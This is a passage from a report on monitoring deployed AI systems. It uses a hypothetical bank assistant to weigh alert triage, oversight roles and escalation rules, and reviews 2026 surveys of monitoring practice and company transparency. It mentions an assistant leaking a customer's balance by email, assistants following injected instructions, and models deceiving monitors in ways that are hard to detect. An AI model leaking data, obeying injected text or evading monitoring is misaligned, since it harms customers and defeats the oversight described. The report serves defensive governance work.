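| Raise the threshold | 260 | 13 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Add a second check | 181 | 9 | 81 | 19 | 7 |

Random sampling is a poor way to catch harm, because reviewing fewer alerts finds proportionally fewer real cases. It is better for estimating how many alerts are real. One day's sample would give an estimate of about 90, give or take 36, and a week of samples would narrow the margin on the daily average to about 14. That may be precise enough for a performance report, but it doesn't help the customers in the 72 real cases that nobody opened.

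The second check is the best of the three under these assumptions. It discards 908 alerts a day, including nine real cases that the bank should keep looking for. Reading 50 of the discarded alerts a day takes two and a half hours and turns up about one real case every two days. If that rate rises, the second classifier may be missing a new kind of harm.

The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every real case they read. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Suppose reviewers spot 75% of the real cases when only 8% of alerts are real, and 95% when nearly half are. They would then find 68 harmful conversations by reading every alert, and 77 by reading the shorter queue left by the second check, with a sixth of the work.

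Harmful conversations also differ in severity. If the assistant moved money or sent data outside the bank, the bank can send the alert straight to a reviewer, whatever its score. Reviewing 40 of these alerts a day would take two hours.

The figures so far cover only the safety queue. Suppose the security team's detector raises another 600 alerts, 240 of them about conversations that the safety detector also flagged. Separate teams would need 84 hours a day to read both queues. If the bank merges the duplicates by trace number and allows four minutes for each merged pair, the total falls to 76 hours. That saves the work of more than one full-time reviewer, but only if reviewers know enough to judge both safety and security.

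### One shared team or four owners

A shared team could have connected the failed task, the email and the complaint on the day the customer called. It needs only one rota for nights and weekends, which matters to a small bank, and cases can't get lost between teams. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who could not tell where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability, and the emailed balance is both.

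Few AI companies have documented such a team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 providers had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and eight providers scored zero for having an executive risk officer. The scores rate the providers' frameworks, so a company may have arrangements that its framework omits.

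Separate owners bring deeper expertise and more independence. Someone who is good at statistics may know little about injection attacks or breach law. A shared team that reports to the head of the product may also be pressed to put 380 annoyed customers a day ahead of a leak that might never happen. For this reason, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises organisations to separate the management of development from that of testing. It also recommends policies that promote regular communication between everyone involved in managing risk.

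Making more people responsible for oversight can weaken it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose an overseer acts on 90% of serious cases when solely responsible, but on only 60% when a colleague might act instead. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%, which is lower than the 90% for one overseer alone.

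The bank could combine the two approaches. All alerts would go into one queue with shared identifiers, each domain would have an owner who sets its thresholds, and every incident would have a single named lead from the first hour. This proposal is a judgement, because none of these sources compares how much harm different arrangements catch. Gaube and colleagues tested how well their framework clarified roles and exposed gaps in four cases, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, but they did not test whether fewer people were hurt.

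### Who decides when domains conflict

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has the most detailed official scheme. It applies to developers of the most capable models and not to the bank, which can still borrow from it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), interprets the part of the Code that divides risk management into four responsibilities.

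| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code | Possible holder at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, and managers under them | The head of digital banking |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | The chief risk officer |
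| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit | Internal audit |

The rule for support and monitoring is the most useful for conflicts between domains. Whoever reports that the assistant is leaking data must not have targets that depend on keeping it online. The Code also expects companies to give people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it has simpler arrangements for smaller companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes allocating responsibilities as a way to structure oversight inside an organisation, but adds that not every method will suit every developer or deployer.

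Somebody has to decide within ten minutes whether to switch off the email tool, which is too little time for a board committee to meet. Gaube and colleagues address this problem by separating three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Each layer can pass a case to another. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading, while a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

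The stakes matter as well as the time available. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) sets the level of human oversight by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a failure would be. An answer about a branch's opening time needs little oversight, but an email containing personal data needs a lot, because the assistant sends it on its own and nobody can take it back.

Put together, these ideas suggest rules like the following for the bank.

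| Decision | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one conversation or tool call | Any reviewer or engineer on duty | Immediately |
| Switch off a tool for all customers | The incident lead | Within minutes |
| Notify the authority and customers | Compliance, without needing the product owner's agreement | Before the legal deadline |
| Switch the tool back on | The head of digital banking and the chief risk officer together | After tests in all four domains |
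| Accept a lasting trade-off | The same two people, or the risk committee if they disagree | At a scheduled meeting |

Stopping is easier than restarting because a short pause usually does less damage than a continuing leak. But a pause can do harm too, and Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements. If one flagged document were enough to switch off uploads, a fraudster could shut down the service at will. The incident lead should therefore choose the narrowest pause that contains the problem.

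The person named in each row must be able to act. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Gaube and colleagues list permissions, skills, willingness and coordination among the requirements for acting. The bank can test this with a 2 a.m. drill in which the engineer on duty has to disable the email tool. An overseer who is responsible but cannot intervene gives a false impression of control and may become a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

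On that Tuesday afternoon, the security team wants the email tool turned off at once, but the performance team wants to keep it on for the 3,000 customers a day who use it to receive statements. The compliance team wants an untouched copy of the system, and the safety team wants to call the customer. The incident lead saves a copy, blocks emails to any address other than the customer's own, and lets statements continue. The safety team warns the customer and the six others, and the compliance team sends its notification before 3 p.m. on Friday.

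The decision on the stricter filter can wait until the scheduled meeting, where the decision-makers will need a single figure that covers both sides of the trade-off. If the filter would refuse 380 more conversations a day and prevent about one leak a month, the bank would be refusing roughly 11,400 more conversations for each leak it prevents.

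## What surveys of monitoring practice found in 2026

Two studies from 2026 covered monitoring across many organisations. Rao and colleagues at NIST held workshops with practitioners and read research papers. Naveed and colleagues reviewed academic publications, preprints and the websites of monitoring products. Both count what people have said or published about monitoring, which can differ from what they do.

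### How NIST arrived at six categories

Rao and colleagues drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants at an event of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the researchers elsewhere give a total of over 250. Participants in the largest workshop proposed categories before they saw the draft. The researchers expanded the reading list to 87 papers, none published after June 2025, then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six final categories.

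Using six categories was partly the researchers' choice. While drafting, they also asked three language models to group the first papers, and told them that about six categories should be enough. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, calls the list of challenges the main contribution and offers the categories as a possible common language.

| NIST category | What it checks | Main gaps and barriers | Nearest of the four domains |
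|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few tools for comparing models; missing baselines and ground truth; drift that is hard to detect | Performance |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Untracked costs beyond computing; scattered logs | Performance |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are good and people can understand the system | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other; little knowledge of who the users are and what they want | Split between performance and safety |
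| Security | Whether the system is open to attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour by a model, which is hard to detect | Security, and safety for misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complicated, changing rules | Compliance |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes "human flourishing" | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widely spread harm; openly released models that are hard to follow | Partly safety, otherwise none |

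Participants wanted to know, for example, whether a system's users were children or doctors, because that changes the stakes. One expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

Harm spread across many people is easy to miss. If the imaginary bank's assistant described overdrafts a little too favourably and 50,000 customers each paid an extra £2 in fees, they would lose £100,000 in total, but probably none of them would report an incident.

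Rao and colleagues found the least material on operational and compliance monitoring. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. The challenges people raised about functionality were mostly about how to monitor it, while those about compliance were mostly about what to monitor.

A lack of material on a subject in the study is weak evidence that few organisations monitor it. The two smaller workshops were mostly asked about gaps, barriers, concerns and open questions. Engineers have measured uptime for decades, so they may have had little to ask about it. The largest workshop drew about twice as many academic researchers as organisations that deploy AI, and nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The study is a good guide to what well-informed people found difficult in spring 2025, but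 not to how common each practice was.

### Four domains, six categories or a list of risks

The NIST scheme has no separate category for safety. Helping a fraudster write a scam letter is misuse, so it comes under security. Flattering users comes under human factors, and harm that falls mostly on certain groups comes under large-scale impacts. Advice to take out a fourth loan could count as a failure of functionality or of human factors. If the bank gave each category to a different team, responsibility for safety would be split among four teams, with no team seeing all the safety problems.

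*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reuses the scheme's six categories for audits but renames the fourth "safety and security". It places discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts, and legal requirements on fairness under compliance.

The main advantage of using four domains is that it is obvious who is responsible for monitoring harm to people. The domains also match the core of the Australian government's list. Their weakness is that some questions don't clearly belong to any of them. An employee who approves 300 refunds an hour without reading them may cause no error, injury, attack or breach for months, so nobody monitoring the four domains has a clear reason to look. The same is true of slow changes in customers' behaviour, such as no longer checking their own statements.

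Using six categories makes an operator consider such questions. The categories also separate the model from the infrastructure, which is useful because different engineers usually repair them, but this can slow a diagnosis. In Anthropic's 2025 faults, answers got worse partly because requests went to the wrong servers, so a team responsible only for answer quality could have spent weeks examining the model. It is also hard to make anyone in a single company responsible for monitoring large-scale impacts. The bank can measure whether its own customers pay more in fees, but not how chatbots affect the public's understanding of debt.

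A third approach starts from each use of the system and what could go wrong with it. One workshop participant asked whether monitoring should be "risk-based, or tailored to the use case", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. Established risk management begins in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues say an organisation must first define the system's intended use, likely users and operating conditions. For frontier AI, they add, it must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse.

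For refunds, the bank's list of risks might include paying an ineligible customer, paying twice, following an injected instruction and losing the record of an approval. These risks cover all four domains, and refund staff would recognise all of them. The list for questions about branch opening times would be much shorter, and the bank would need much less monitoring.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a statistical version, in which an operator states each requirement as a limit and estimates the risk that the system is breaking it. Suppose the bank decides that at most one refund in 1,000 may go to an ineligible customer. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds and find no such case, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, because a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would produce a sample with no cases only about 5% of the time. If they find one case, the upper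 end of the estimate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the bank can no longer be 95% confident that it has met the limit.

Monitoring works best when people agree on what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues contrast fairness, for which there are rules such as the four-fifths rule, with safety, which researchers often expect to recognise when they see it. A requirement such as "no harmful advice about debt" is too vague to test as it stands. A list of risks also omits any that its writers did not foresee, and measures designed for one use may not suit another. A workshop participant complained that differences between uses stopped their organisation from building common monitoring tools.

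The bank could choose its signals based on the risks of each use, assign each signal to one of the four domain owners, and then check the signals against NIST's six categories for omissions. Neither study tested whether any of these arrangements catches more failures, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

### What the 94 sources monitor

Naveed and colleagues' search returned 7,186 results. They screened these down to 60 sources and found another 34 by following citations. The final 94 sources include 37 academic publications and 57 items of "grey literature", meaning material published outside academic journals and conferences. The grey literature consists of 39 product websites, 16 preprints, a blog and a technical report. Some preprints come from universities and some academic papers come from companies, so the two categories don't cleanly separate academia from industry.

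The most frequently monitored properties are service health (including speed, errors and cost), changes in inputs, safety, and changes in predictions. Far fewer sources cover compliance, the quality of document retrieval or the model's reasoning. The least monitored property is change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which only two sources cover.

That last figure probably overstates the neglect of this kind of drift, which ruined the bank's loan model when a large employer closed. Many more sources monitor accuracy against actual outcomes, and a fall in accuracy would reveal the same problem, though not its cause.

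The two studies seem to contradict each other on service health, which is near the bottom of NIST's count and at the top of the review's. Both results are plausible, because vendors advertise charts of response times and costs on their product websites, while people at a workshop about difficulties have little reason to bring them up. The studies also differ on safety, which is among the most monitored properties in the review but has no category in NIST's count. Both studies found little on compliance, and their agreement makes that result somewhat more convincing. However, a bank's compliance checks may appear mainly in internal audit files, which neither study could search.

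Naveed and colleagues also divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's outputs, an agent's steps, the servers, and the application with its business results. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. Five of those are commercial products. Only agents have the third layer, so four layers would be complete coverage for a loan model, but many sources cover just one or two. An operator that watches only the model's outputs can see that the assistant quotes the wrong fee, but not that the documents it reads are out of date.

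Academic publications concentrate on data and predictions, especially for models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. Only grey literature covers agents' tasks, retrieval quality and model reasoning, and it provides most of the coverage of safety and the quality of generated text. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 46 are grey literature, including 33 product websites. The bank could therefore find academic studies to help it choose a monitor for its loan model, but it would depend mostly on what vendors say when choosing one for its assistant.

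### How many monitors anyone has tested in public

Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The other 16 report practitioners' experiences.

| Evidence in the source | Academic publications | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in live use | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| **Total** | **24** | **54** | **78** |

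A third of the academic publications include a live evaluation, compared with one in 54 of the others. But people working in industry carried out six of the nine live evaluations and published five of those six academically, so companies can evidently run such tests when they choose to.

Many vendor websites give usage figures instead of test results. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. Sentry also reports that incidents are resolved 20 to 30% faster with its product. None of these figures measures what share of real faults a tool catches or how many false alarms it raises. Even the formal evaluations mostly measure detection and speed, and rarely whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results.

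These counts show that a buyer can find very little public evidence about how well most of these tools work, particularly for generative AI. The tools in the 45 sources without an evaluation may still work, since a sales page is unlikely to report a careful experiment and a vendor may have test results that it shows only to customers. The count also gives a research prototype the same weight as a cloud service with thousands of users. Naveed and colleagues did not grade the quality of their sources, and they excluded grey literature whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors.

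### Problems that tools rarely address

Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources report each monitoring problem and how many address it. The right-hand column uses a generous standard, counting a source as addressing a problem if it tackles at least one aspect of it.

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
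| Choosing between goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Ground truth that arrives late or never | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| No accepted monitoring standards | 9 | 2 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

The most commonly reported problem, raised by 31 sources, is finding which of several connected components caused a fault. Only a few sources offer methods for doing this. For drift detection, twice as many sources offer methods as report difficulty.

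This comparison is itself biased, because about a quarter of all mentions of problems come from product websites, whose owners have a reason to emphasise the problems they sell solutions to. Organisational problems may therefore look rarer than they are, since software is much better at improving a chart than at settling which department should respond to it. Rao and colleagues' participants raised similar difficulties, including the shortage of qualified staff and the cost of keeping people involved as systems grow. They also worried that organisations monitor whatever data is easiest to get. For the bank, that could mean a detailed dashboard of response times but no regular check of whether customers received correct advice about debt.

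### What companies disclose

Outsiders can also look at what AI companies publish about their monitoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The new indicators cover monitoring more closely than before, including whether a company discloses security and misuse incidents, how often it enforces its usage policy, and whether it summarises user feedback.

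The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop may come from the new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But most companies that appeared in both editions also lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. This range suggests that real differences in disclosure also contributed.

Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" on both subjects, which are also the ones the public could learn most about from monitoring after release. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the nine US companies scored higher on average than the four others, although the two lowest scorers are also American. The gap came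 mainly from disclosures about usage, impact measurement and accountability.

A company with a low score may still track misuse closely but publish nothing, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Another company may publish a reporting procedure that its staff seldom follow. The bank can therefore use the index to find suppliers whose disclosures it can check, but it still has to check them.

Public information about the safety of agents is also scarce. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%) in their index of 30 agents. Across all 1,350 entries, which also cover topics such as price and technical design, only 17% lacked public information. Only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may leave out the tools and permissions that let an agent move money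 or send emails.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. A bank will probably learn more about how a supplier monitors its agent if it asks before signing the contract.
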